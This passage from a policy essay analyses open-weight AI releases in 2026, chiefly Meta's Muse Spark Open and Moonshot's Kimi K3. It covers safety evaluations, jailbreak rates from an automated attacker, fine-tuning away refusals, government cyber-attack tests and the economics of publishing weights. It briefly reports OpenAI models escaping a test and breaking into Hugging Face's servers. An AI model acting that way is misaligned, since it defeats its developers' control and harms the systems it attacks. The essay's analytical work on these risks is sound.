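| Filtering of training data | In the weights | It remains, but users can teach the model the missing material or supply documents |
| Training to refuse | In the weights | It remains until somebody trains it away |
| Filters around the model | On Meta's servers | Whoever runs a copy decides whether to have any |
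| Detection of persistent misuse | On Meta's servers | Meta cannot see how people use their copies |
| Monitoring of long-term behaviour | On Meta's servers | Meta cannot see how people use their copies |

Meta's most impressive safety scores came from testing the product as users would encounter it, including the protections on Meta's servers. Meta AI refused 98.0 percent of one set of hazardous biology requests, compared with 75.4 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, and 99.4 percent of a set about chemical agents. The scores do not show how often the model would refuse if someone ran the weights without those protections.

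The model alone was easier to manipulate. Meta used an automated attacker that adjusted its approach over several messages, and it got Muse Spark to break the company's content rules in 44.6 percent of cases, compared with 37.6 percent for GPT-5.4 and 31.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. These attempts covered forbidden requests in general, and Muse Spark may well have resisted requests about weapons better. Human testers from outside Meta also found a handful of ways around the safeguards. Meta fixed most of them in Meta AI before the launch, but it could not do that for a copy on somebody else's computer.

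The April evaluation also left out malicious fine-tuning, the most important test for an open-weight release and one OpenAI had used on gpt-oss. Meta skipped it because it assumed "a user without access to model weights", which was sensible for a closed product. Meta did test a "helpful-only" version that had never learned to refuse. That test shows roughly what the model could do for an attacker who had removed its refusals, but not what it might learn from further training on, say, records of failed laboratory experiments.

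Two other parts of the evaluation depended on the model staying closed. In tests of multi-step harmful tasks using software tools, Muse Spark complied with 26.0 percent of requests, compared with 10.2 percent for GPT-5.4 and 8.2 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. In most of its tests of this kind, Meta assumed that users could connect their own tools. Meta AI did not yet allow this, so Meta treated those tests as a baseline for future products. But anyone with the weights can connect any tools they like. Meta also postponed a full assessment of whether Muse Spark could help a group with extensive resources develop a new kind of biological weapon, planning to do it when a future deployment called for it.

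Meta did not claim that this evidence would justify publishing the weights, and it promised additional reports if it deployed the model in substantially different contexts. In June, Meta (2026) examined a version called Muse Spark Contemplating and found the same safeguards still adequate, but that version was also available only within Meta AI.

### The evidence for publishing in October

Meta's October announcement offered much less evidence. Meta wrote that it had given Muse Spark Open additional safety training because open weights raise concerns of their own. It described the results as "strong safeguards across risk categories measured" and said the model "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". The announcement does not give the model's risk rating before or after safeguards, or mention malicious fine-tuning. Meta put detailed results in a model card, a document that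 accompanies the weights on Hugging Face, and promised a full evaluation report "soon".

People could therefore download the weights before Meta had published the full evaluation report, and it is unclear whether Meta has published it since. The report on the closed model was also late, dated 20 days after the launch. But if a reader had found a serious mistake in that report, Meta could still have withdrawn the model, which it cannot do with Muse Spark Open.

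The April version of Meta's framework sets no deadline for publishing or updating a report, and doesn't require Meta to finish either before it uploads the weights. Meta promises to publish a report for each major release "in a timely manner in connection with the deployment", and to update an existing report promptly when circumstances materially change its risk assessment. It gives a move from closed deployment to open release as an example of such a change.

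It is also hard to tell which thresholds Muse Spark Open met. In October Meta referred to a "Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework", whereas the April document is called the Advanced AI Scaling Framework. Meta may have changed only the title, but when it replaced the Frontier AI Framework with the April document, it changed the contents significantly as well as the name.

Under the April rules, Meta could publish a high-risk model only if the safeguards that remained after publication were good enough. Meta could have concluded that version 1.2 qualified for any of several reasons. It might have rated the model below high risk, perhaps because it had removed more hazardous material from the training data. This would be the most reassuring explanation, but it would be somewhat surprising, since Meta had presented each new version as more capable than the last. Meta might instead have rated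 the model as high risk and decided that the additional safety training made up for losing the safeguards on its servers. Or the renamed framework might have less demanding thresholds for release.

If Meta relied on the safety training, its case is weak. Casper and colleagues reported that even the best defences against harmful retraining fail quickly, and Meta has made retraining easy. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) says the release supports fine-tuning on examples and reinforcement learning. Most people will use these tools for harmless purposes, such as adapting the model to a company's own code, but the same tools can train a model to stop refusing harmful requests. An attacker would still need suitable data and considerably more computing power than the two desktop computers it takes to run Muse Spark Open, but could rent the hardware.

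Meta's April findings on cybersecurity are also a poor guide to the October release. Muse Spark got its low risk rating largely because it was weak at hacking, but Meta announced "major gains" in coding and in the use of tools and computers with version 1.1. It describes Muse Spark Open as excelling at complex software engineering and long tasks. Finding flaws in other people's software requires the same abilities. They also make the model less likely to have the general weaknesses that limited gpt-oss at hacking. A sound decision to publish would have required new cyber tests that assumed no monitoring by Meta. Meta's claim to have covered "the most severe risks" suggests that it ran some.

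### Meta's reasons

Meta's public case for publication was about access and competition. In August, Zuckerberg argued in *The Future is for Everyone* that spreading AI widely is safer than leaving it to a few institutions. Fox Business quotes him calling open-source AI a "positive and important force". Fortune reports that he also presented open models as a way to challenge the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, whose models were getting close to the best American ones.

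These are serious arguments, but they also applied in April. They explain why Meta wanted to publish some model eventually, but don't show that version 1.2 was safe enough to publish. The competition argument is somewhat relevant to safety, because Muse Spark Open adds less danger if Chinese open-weight models can already do the same things. Meta would have to show this for chemical and biological weapons in particular, and similar scores on general tests would not be enough. Even then, the comparison would count for little under a framework that leaves rival models out of its baseline.

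In October Meta gave a simpler reason for publishing, that it wanted everyone to have "access to the best models". Three days earlier it had launched a better model, Muse Wonder, without publishing it. Kitson's account of Wang's reasons suggests that Meta kept Muse Wonder closed partly for security. A company can reasonably publish an older model while holding back one whose risks it understands less well. The policy also protects revenue, because customers who want the strongest model have to get it from Meta.

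The licences fit either motive. Anyone may use Muse Glimmer, the smallest of these models, for nearly any purpose under Apache 2.0. Muse Spark Open is covered by the Muse Model License, whose "limited commercial terms" let "many developers" use it for free, so presumably some others must pay or negotiate. Muse Wonder has no public licence for its weights. Meta kept more control over the more capable models, which are likely to be both more dangerous and more valuable. But the commercial terms do very little to contain the danger, because people who want help with a weapon can ignore them, as they could with Llama's licence.

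The timing is ambiguous too. Version 1.2 had lost much of its commercial value by October because Meta had released two stronger generations since August, which suggests that Meta gave up less by publishing it then than it would have in August. But Meta committed to publishing it in August, when version 1.2 was still its best model on the market, so it was not simply deciding to give away a product it had already replaced. Meta may have expected to replace the model soon, or may have been willing to accept the loss.

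People who favour open models had reasons to complain in both months. Meta released no weights in April, and in October it released them under a licence that apparently does not let every business use them freely. The Open Source Initiative had criticised the same kind of restriction in Llama's licence. Meeting this objection would mean fewer restrictions, while meeting the objection about weapons would mean more. Removing the commercial terms would make Muse Spark Open more open but leave its dangers almost unchanged.

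### Who could have stopped the release

Under the April framework, Meta's Chief AI Officer and its Director of Alignment and Risk make the main safety decisions. They rate each model's risk before safeguards are applied, then decide whether to ask for more testing, require better safeguards or approve the model. Under one passage, either official can make this second decision, but under another, deployment requires the Chief AI Officer's approval. The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, supervises the Director, so Wang most likely has the final say.

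Wang is therefore responsible for Meta's progress in AI and also decides whether its models are safe enough to release. This has some advantages, because he can order changes to a model and give the safety staff the computing power they need, but it also gives him a personal interest in the decision. Other teams at Meta, including legal, policy, risk and compliance, took part in the review of Muse Spark, and a separate internal group periodically checks the company's risk management. But the framework only requires Wang and the Director to consult colleagues, and Meta describes no way for those colleagues to overrule them.

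The Director is also responsible for updating the framework, again under the Chief AI Officer, and Meta reviews it at least once a year. If a model fails a threshold, Meta can retrain the model, add safeguards or change the threshold. A threshold does not restrain a developer that can easily change it after seeing the results, although revisions are often justified because the tests available in April 2026 may look crude a year later.

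In August Meta announced a change that could help with this. Its board of directors will have authority over the safety criteria for future releases, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. If the board has to approve the criteria, Wang and the Director can no longer relax them on their own. However, the announcement concerned the criteria, not the approval of each model. Meta did not mention the board in its October announcement, so it is unclear whether the directors approved the thresholds that Muse Spark Open met.

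The board's independence also has limits. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), a filing with the US securities regulator, shows that Chan Zuckerberg holding companies had about 56.1 percent of the votes on 20 October 2026. That day they approved a new class of Meta shares by written consent, without needing any other shareholder's vote. A special committee of independent directors had first reviewed the plan and unanimously recommended it, so Meta's directors can review a proposal separately from its controlling shareholder. But a shareholder with a majority of the votes can normally replace directors, and they would know this when deciding whether to block a release that Zuckerberg wanted. Directors also owe their legal duties mainly to the company and its shareholders, while an attack aided by a published model would mostly harm other people.

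Meta's employees can object confidentially. In its framework, Meta promises to protect them from retaliation if they report in good faith that the company has broken its own rules, or that a catastrophic risk endangers the public. All such reports ultimately go to the internal governance group, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. Wang is the Chief AI Officer, so he would be among those receiving a report from an employee who thought he had approved a dangerous release.

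People outside Meta had even less influence. Meta consults external experts "where appropriate", so it decides whom to consult and when. Apollo Research could report what it found in April but had no power to delay the launch. The framework does not provide for a public comment period before a release or an appeal afterwards.

Meta has since accepted some outside scrutiny in principle. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that Meta and other large AI companies signed a White House accord, agreeing to internal controls, independent audits and oversight by their boards. An auditor allowed to inspect the tests before publication could tell the board, and perhaps the public, that Meta had not done enough. But the accord is voluntary, and unless the White House gives it legal force, which it is considering, Meta could still publish the weights over the auditor's objections.

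## Kimi K3 and the problem of many owners

Meta's exclusive rights let it choose when to publish Muse Spark, but gave it no control over other companies' comparable models. On 27 July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of its best model, Kimi K3, eleven days after launching it. Each developer owns only its own weights, so a dangerous capability that several developers have stays contained only until the least cautious of them publishes its weights.

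### The release

K3 has 2.8 trillion weights, more than three times as many as Muse Spark Open. *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) describes it as the largest open-weight model so far. *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (Willison, 2026) gives the download size as 1.56 terabytes, so the model would not fit in the memory of the two desktop computers that can run Meta's model. Most people would have to pay a hosting company to run it. OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, was already offering K3 from seven such companies, most at Moonshot's own prices.

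Moonshot had good commercial reasons to publish. The technology blog Interconnected recounts that the first Kimi model was closed and attracted so little interest that the company decided to open the later ones. K3, by contrast, was so popular that within days of its launch demand exceeded Moonshot's computing capacity and the company stopped accepting new subscribers. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) suggests that publishing the weights could spread K3 far beyond Moonshot's computers and help it compete with closed American systems.

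Moonshot AI's licence lets anyone use, alter, redistribute or sell the model without paying, subject to two main commercial conditions. A business that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if its group takes in more than $20 million over any 12 months. Very large commercial products must display the name "Kimi K3". Users must also obey applicable laws, but the licence has no list of forbidden uses like Llama's. Since Meta could hardly enforce its list against the users who mattered most, the omission probably makes little difference to containment.

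### What the government testers found

According to Quartz (2026), Moonshot said K3 outperformed every rival except Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested how well it could hack. They published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July, four days before the weights came out.

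One test, ExploitBench, gives a model a known flaw in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser and measures how far the model gets towards taking control. K3 scored 32 percent. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had been the best open-weight model at hacking in June and scored 24 percent. K3 did not reach the most serious stage, running code of its choice on the target, in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest closed models reached it in about 20.

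The other test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

| Model | Average progress (of 32 steps) | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| Strongest US closed models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

UK AISI and CAISI concluded from a simulation that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once somebody has given it access to the network and told it to attack. Real networks are often harder to attack because they have defenders and alarms, which the simulation lacked.

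K3 attempted all of these attacks despite its safeguards. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability, but ordinary customers get those models with the safeguards on. K3 is therefore closer to the American models in usefulness to a criminal than the scores suggest.

K3 probably added marginal risk as NTIA defines it, because it was clearly better at hacking than the best previous open-weight model, released less than six weeks earlier. But the assessment was preliminary and covered only hacking, so it doesn't show whether K3 could help someone make a biological weapon.

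### A lag of four to seven months

In July 2026, AISI also estimated how far open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber capability. It had not yet tested K3 for this purpose, so its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. For each, AISI looked for a closed model that performed about equally well and counted the months between the two releases.

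AISI first tested the models on 70 short tasks, from some a data analyst might manage to others that require more than ten years' experience in security. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months before it, and V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI then ran longer simulated attacks, including one on the company network it later used to test K3. GLM-5.2 got as far in these as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older.

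The four-to-seven-month range therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than open-weight models generally. On the simulated company network, V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which is seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was released. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it had only a few such simulations. However, it made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so it may have slightly underestimated them.

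Other estimates are similar. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also rates the model as equal to Opus 4.6 at hacking, but rates its overall ability as equal to that of GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a longer lag of eight months for that model, also across several kinds of ability. The gap seems to be narrowing, since AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

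A lag measured this way shows how long open models took to catch up with past closed models, but they may take longer to match the next advance. In April 2026 two closed models, Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen. AISI warns that its estimate does not predict whether open models will match these jumps, and K3 had not done so by July. K3 scored 32 percent on ExploitBench, while GPT-5.5 scored 41 percent and Mythos Preview 57 percent in CAISI's earlier tests, although the two rounds may not be exactly comparable.

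### The least cautious owner

Anthropic can sue anyone who steals Mythos Preview's weights, but not a company that independently trains an equally capable model. That company owns its weights and may publish them. As more developers reach a given level of capability, more of them can end its containment by publishing their weights, without anyone else's consent.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) describes the general problem that when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, whoever judges it most favorably decides whether it happens. One of its examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same but had not. Austin reportedly thought that a few rabbits could do little harm, but their descendants destroyed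 large areas of farmland.

In the mathematical version, each of *N* people estimates the value of the action and acts if the estimate is positive. Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. If the action is harmful, a person acts only when the error is large enough to make the estimate positive. Call the chance of that *p*. If the errors are independent, the chance that everyone refrains is (1 − *p*)^*N*, so the chance that at least one person acts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

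If each owner of a dangerous model has a 10 percent chance of publishing it, the chance that at least one of five owners publishes is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41 percent. With twenty owners, it is 88 percent. The 10 percent is only an illustration, so the table also gives results for more and less cautious owners.

| Number of owners | Each has a 5% chance | Each has a 10% chance | Each has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
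| 1 | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 23% | 41% | 67% |
| 20 | 64% | 88% | 99% |

With twenty owners, halving each owner's chance of publishing the weights reduces the chance that any of them will publish only from 88 to 64 percent. To reduce it to 10 percent, each owner's chance would have to be about half a percent.

These results hold even if, as Bostrom and colleagues assume, everyone cares only about the common good and nobody's estimates are biased towards action. An owner who also expects to profit from publishing would be more likely to go ahead.

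The model assumes that the action is harmful. If publishing the weights would do more good than harm, having many owners is an advantage, since one of them will probably publish even if the rest are too timid. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* supports this point with historical cases, arguing that people who defied the majority have often turned out to be right. Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record is unclear, and mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have been so deferential that some defiance was useful. This is a fair reply, but neither it nor the arithmetic can settle whether AI developers are too cautious or too bold. The arithmetic does explain why caution among most owners gives little protection if a release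 is dangerous.

### Owners who copy and compete

Real developers do not decide independently. They read the same research and use many of the same tests, so an accident might alarm all of them, and a flawed test might reassure all of them. If their decisions were perfectly correlated, twenty owners would be no more likely than one to publish a model, with a 10 percent chance that all of them published and a 90 percent chance that none did. For a given level of individual caution, correlation makes it less likely that anyone publishes but more likely that several publish at once.

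Competition can also make each owner less cautious. OpenAI and Meta pointed to Chinese open-weight models when they explained why they were publishing their own. If that pressure raised each owner's chance of publishing from 10 to 20 percent, the chance that at least one of five publishes would rise from 41 to 67 percent. A first release also makes later ones easier to defend because they add less risk.

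Some developers depend on others for their progress. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports that Z.ai missed its planned November release of GLM-5.5, partly because American companies had become better at preventing distillation. Since 19 November, a US rule has also restricted Chinese companies' access to large amounts of advanced computing power abroad. If Moonshot loses that access entirely, it reportedly expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more. These accounts come from unnamed sources, but if they are right, closed developers and the US government can delay other owners from developing dangerous models that they could then publish.

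Owners could also coordinate deliberately. Bostrom and colleagues recommend that each person consider what it would mean to be the only one in favour, and act only if the benefits still look large enough. In their model, the required benefit grows quickly with the number of people. They also suggest voting or deferring to existing laws, but warn that deferring to national laws can recreate the problem among countries, because the country with the most favourable view of an action will allow it. An American ban on publishing models like Kimi K3 would not by itself have stopped Moonshot from publishing in China.

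### The distillation claim against Moonshot

Washington's main public complaint about K3 was that Moonshot had stolen American technology. On 22 July Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, accused the company of distilling Fable. The Washington Examiner's *White House accuses Chinese Moonshot AI model of stealing US technology* quotes his claim that Moonshot had built an internal platform that switched between ways of accessing American models to avoid detection. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* reports that he also said Moonshot had obtained restricted Nvidia chips and used others in Thailand.

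China's government rejected the charge on the day the weights came out. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the ministry argued that the charge lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models. It also noted that nearly 200 US start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open models.

If Anthropic sued Moonshot and proved that the distillation took place, its simplest claim would probably be for breach of its terms of service. But a programmer in Brazil who downloaded K3 from Hugging Face never accepted those terms. A trade-secret claim would be harder, since the legality of distillation is disputed. Even if it succeeded, Anthropic would have no obvious exclusive right to K3's weights, because Moonshot's training produced a different set of numbers rather than a copy of Fable's weights.

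A court could still award damages or order Moonshot to stop distributing the model, although an American court might struggle to enforce either in China. Even if Moonshot and Hugging Face both complied, people would keep the copies they had already downloaded. Anthropic would be in much the same position as the film industry was in with DeCSS.

A House committee approved a bill in April 2026 that would require the government to assess cases of distillation, publish a list of those responsible and authorise sanctions against them, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. Sanctions might deter future releases, but they would not recall models already released. They can also strain diplomatic relations. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Trump administration delayed listing those companies to avoid friction with Beijing,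 although an interagency panel had approved the move.

The government might find it easier to restrict companies that host K3 than to ban downloading it. Interconnected cites Peter Harrell, a former Biden administration official, who thinks it unclear whether courts would allow a ban on downloads alone, because a download could count as an exempt transfer of information. But Moonshot's licence requires large hosting companies to sign an agreement with it, and the government could more plausibly block such a contract. Blocking it would make K3 less convenient for American businesses. *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) objects that everyone else in the world could still get the model.

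### What a few months' delay is worth

Temporary containment can still be useful. AISI describes the lag as "preparation time", during which defenders can use the best closed models before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. Suppose a closed model finds a flaw in widely used web-server software in January, and an open-weight model that can find it comes out in June. The software's maintainers have about five months to write a fix and persuade people to install it. The closed model's owner makes this possible by keeping the weights secret, and a theft in January would have taken away most of that time.

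The delay helps only if closed developers give defenders access and users install the fixes. A large technology company may install them within days, while a hospital with old equipment may need much longer. Biological threats would probably be harder to prepare for, because developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes longer than fixing software. AISI's estimate covers only hacking, so the time available to prepare for biological threats could also be quite different.

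Open-weight models can also help defenders. In July 2026, an unreleased OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, and Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 in its response. Such models are also cheap to run. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with comparable Anthropic models. The lower price helps both small companies checking their own networks and criminals who want to attack many companies.

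By AISI's figures, defenders had less time in mid-2026 than through most of 2025. If the chip restrictions slow Moonshot as much as the company reportedly expects, defenders could gain six months or more before its next major release. But that extra time would come from American export policy, since Moonshot has shown no sign of wanting to keep its weights secret.

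## Whether owners and the public want the same thing

An owner's freedom to publish matters more because owners can gain from releases that harm other people. Moonshot published Kimi K3 to win customers, which also gave many small businesses a cheap, capable model. But if a criminal used K3 to attack a hospital, Moonshot would probably pay for little or none of the damage, so it had little financial reason to consider that damage when deciding whether to publish.

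### Why firms give away what they could keep

Software companies gave away valuable technology long before anyone published model weights. *The Host's Dilemma* (Barnett, 2010) calls this strategic forfeiture and explains it as a way to reassure customers. Suppose a hospital spends two years building its records system around one developer's model. The developer could then double its price, because switching would waste the hospital's work. A careful hospital would foresee this and not build the system. Giving up the power to raise the price is more convincing than promising to keep it low. If the hospital has its own copy of the weights under a permanent licence, it can keep using them whatever the developer does. The developer then has to earn money from something it still controls, such as hosting, technical support or a better model.

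The strategy works only if the owner cannot easily withdraw the weights. If Meta could switch off every copy of Llama, its customers would have the same worry as before. Open weights are therefore commercially attractive partly because their release is irreversible. This gives developers a business reason to keep it irreversible, even though that also makes a dangerous release very hard to correct.

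Barnett finds that open and closed companies end up rather similar, because both give away some things and charge for others. Companies pay for most of the work on the leading open-source projects and supply many of the people who run them.

A firm may also give something away to weaken a competitor. *A New Dynamism in the Public Domain* (Merges, 2004) describes how the drug company Merck spent several million dollars on a public database of human gene sequences, starting in 1995. Other firms were trying to patent short pieces of genes, and Merck feared it would need dozens of licences to develop one drug. Nobody can patent a sequence that is already public, so Merck wanted the sequences published first. By 1998 the database held more than 800,000 of them.

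In 2001 IBM spent a billion dollars on Linux, a free operating system, with a single opponent in mind, Microsoft, although it could not own the result. IBM made its money from consulting, hardware and other software, all of which depended on an operating system, and Microsoft controlled the dominant one. Customers who distrusted Microsoft might have distrusted a system owned by IBM just as much, but nobody could use ownership of Linux to exploit them.

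Publishing model weights is more like releasing Linux than like releasing Merck's database, because it takes no legal rights away from rival developers but gives their customers a free alternative. Merges welcomes such gifts and writes of people who give away creative work that "For the public, motive is irrelevant". This is true of a gene sequence or a song, which is useful whatever the giver's reasons. But a model that is good at breaking into computer networks can also hurt people who never downloaded it, so the public also needs to know what harm the model could do.

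Mark Zuckerberg explained Meta's version of the strategy in a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He wrote that Meta did not rely on selling access to models, so publishing Llama did not undercut its revenue as it would a closed developer's. He also wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's technology, because Apple had restricted what Meta could build for the iPhone. He argued that the public would benefit too, and Fortune (2025) quotes his claim that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future" because it would spread access and power.

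By the time Zuckerberg published his August 2026 essay, Meta planned to offer free AI agents to billions of people and to auction extra computing power to those willing to pay. It had more to lose than in 2024 by giving away its best model, but it still had reasons to give away others. Sunil (2026), in *Meta to release new AI model’s weights*, quotes Neil Shah of the market research firm Counterpoint, who sees an "insatiable demand" for open models that are not Chinese. Shah adds that small models running on people's own devices spare Meta the cost of running them in data centres.

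### Why firms keep weights closed

The most obvious reason for owners to withhold weights is sales. Once the weights are public, any hosting company whose licence allows it can sell access to the model without having paid for the training. Even a short period without such competition is worth a lot. Zuckerberg calls a two-month lead over competitors "incredibly valuable". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works for OpenAI, argued in June 2026 that developers have only a few months after a release before competition reduces their margins (quoted in Willison, 2026).

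If that is right, the cost of publishing a model falls quickly as it ages, which helps explain why companies tend to publish models somewhat behind their best. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) notes that OpenAI released gpt-oss two days before its stronger closed model, GPT-5. Meta published Muse Spark Open three days after launching Muse Wonder.

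Developers also benefit from keeping weights secret, because anyone who has them can study the model's structure and train it further, which saves a competitor much of the trouble of distillation. Closed developers also face less legal risk because they can monitor and suspend users, while the developer of a published model may face claims over versions that strangers have altered. AI Frontiers argues that vague liability rules therefore favour closed developers.

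### What the owner counts and what the public counts

An externality is a harm or benefit of a decision that falls on people other than the one who decides. Publishing weights has both kinds, because other people gain a useful model and also suffer most of the harm if somebody misuses it. An owner interested only in money compares its own gain with its own share of the harm, while the public, which includes the owner, has to compare everyone's gains with all of the harm.

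Two invented examples, with figures in billions of dollars, show what can go wrong. In both, a closed model does no harm, a simplification that favors closed models.

| | Owner's gain | Others' gain | Expected harm | Owner's net result | Public's net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, closed | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| First model, open | 2 | 3 | 10 | 1.9 | −5 |
| Second model, closed | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
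| Second model, open | 2 | 3 | 0.1 | At most 2 | 4.9 |

Publishing the first model carries a 1 percent chance of a disaster that would cost $1 trillion, so the expected harm is $10 billion. But the owner can lose only $10 billion before it goes bankrupt, so its own expected loss is $0.1 billion. It publishes because it expects a net gain of $1.9 billion from publishing and only $1 billion from not publishing. The public's expected net benefit falls from $2 billion to −$5 billion, a loss of $7 billion.

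The second model is nearly harmless, but its owner withholds it because selling access earns 3, while publishing would earn 2. Publication would have left the public $0.9 billion better off.

The same comparison works for any figures. Let *a* be the extra gain to the owner from publishing, *b* the extra gain to everyone else, *H* the expected harm, and *s* the share of the harm that falls on the owner. The owner publishes if *a* > *sH*, while publication benefits the public if *a* + *b* > *H*. The owner leaves out *b* and the harm to other people, (1 − *s*)*H*, and so is too reluctant to publish when *b* is larger than that harm and too willing when it is smaller.

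Making the owner pay for all the harm would correct only one of these errors. Suppose *a* is 1, *b* is 2 and *H* is 2. Publication would leave the public $1 billion better off, but an owner who had to pay the full $2 billion would withhold the model, because its own gain would be only $1 billion.

In practice, estimating *H* is the hard part. A benchmark can measure how well a model answers questions about virology, but nobody can use the score to reliably estimate the probability that someone will cause an epidemic. Sensible people can therefore agree on what to compare and still disagree about whether to release a model.

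Outsiders also cannot infer an owner's motives from its decision. Suppose the second model were as dangerous as the first, with an expected harm of 10 if published. Its owner would still withhold it, because withholding earns 3 and publishing earns 2, but withholding would now be better for the public too. The owner could truthfully say that secrecy was safer, and a critic could truthfully reply that it was also more profitable.

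Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark in April 2026, and either safety or profit could explain the decision. Meta had a safety concern, and Zuckerberg had warned in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced, but it also had a product to sell. A decision that clearly cost the owner money would be stronger evidence that it shared the public's interest in safety. OpenAI's delay of gpt-oss for extra safety tests is an example, but it lasted only a few weeks.

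Zuckerberg accepts that no one person should make such decisions alone. He writes in his essay that Meta's board will approve the safety criteria and review whether each release meets them. That might catch a careless judgment about *H*, but it would do less to address the difference between Meta's interests and the public's.

### The argument for keeping the most capable weights closed

In 2023, soon after Meta published Llama 2, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first. They also argued that developers could get many of the benefits of publishing in other ways, such as giving outside researchers controlled access. Their warning was mostly about models that did not exist yet. Since then, Meta has rated Muse Spark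 as high risk and OpenAI has rated Astra as Critical in cybersecurity.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang took a similar view in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). They compared the most dangerous AI to the materials for nuclear weapons, which governments try to keep away from terrorists. Hendrycks ran a non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, and advised xAI. Schmidt had been chief executive of Google and invested in technology companies. Wang ran Scale AI, which sold training data to AI developers, and has since overseen Meta's release of Muse Spark Open. He may consider that model not dangerous enough to withhold, which would be consistent with the paper, but his employer now gains from publishing some models.

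Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave the most specific version of the argument in July 2026. He fears that a capable enough model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily obtained materials. Developing and distributing a defence would take years even if all went well, as it did with Covid vaccines. If attack is that much faster than defence, giving everyone the same model helps attackers more than defenders.

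This argument applies only to models with dangerous capabilities. Amodei calls other open-weight models a public good. He also opposes banning American businesses from using Chinese open-weight models, because legitimate businesses are unlikely to use them for terrorism. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Anthropic sells access to closed models. *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (Axios, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to the Trump administration, and other critics suspect regulatory capture, in which established companies use safety rules to keep out competitors. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, replied that he had "never advocated" a ban on open-weight models (*Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, Axios, 2026). His statement supports that narrow claim, since in it he argues against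 a ban that would have protected his company. But he also wants tighter controls on selling chips to China and a crackdown on distillation, which may be good policies but would both slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

One reply to the case for secrecy is that developers are not very good at containing their own models. In *Open Models, Closed Minds*, Stout (2026) points to the OpenAI models that escaped from a test in July 2026 and broke into Hugging Face's servers. He thinks the leading laboratories should show they can control their own systems before asking governments to restrict anyone else's. This is a fair demand, but it does not make publication safer. A developer that loses control of a model on its own servers can still shut it down, which it could not do with a published model.

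An essay in AI Frontiers gives a better reply, that safeguards in the model are only one line of defence. Companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers, fertiliser sellers can watch for suspicious purchases, and security firms can fix flaws in software. The essay also claimed in August 2025 that even the best models gave bad actors negligible advantages. That claim was already doubtful, because OpenAI had begun treating ChatGPT Agent as High capability in biology the month before, and the claim looks much weaker now.

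Zuckerberg also prefers to control materials. He points out that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades but have rarely done so, perhaps because there is little money in it. He says he would change course if harmful examples appeared. Controlling materials makes sense whether or not developers publish weights. His historical point is weaker, because many people who wanted such weapons may have lacked the skill to make them, which a model could supply. Waiting for harmful examples is a poor plan for open weights in particular, because by then the model will be on thousands of computers.

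### The argument for openness

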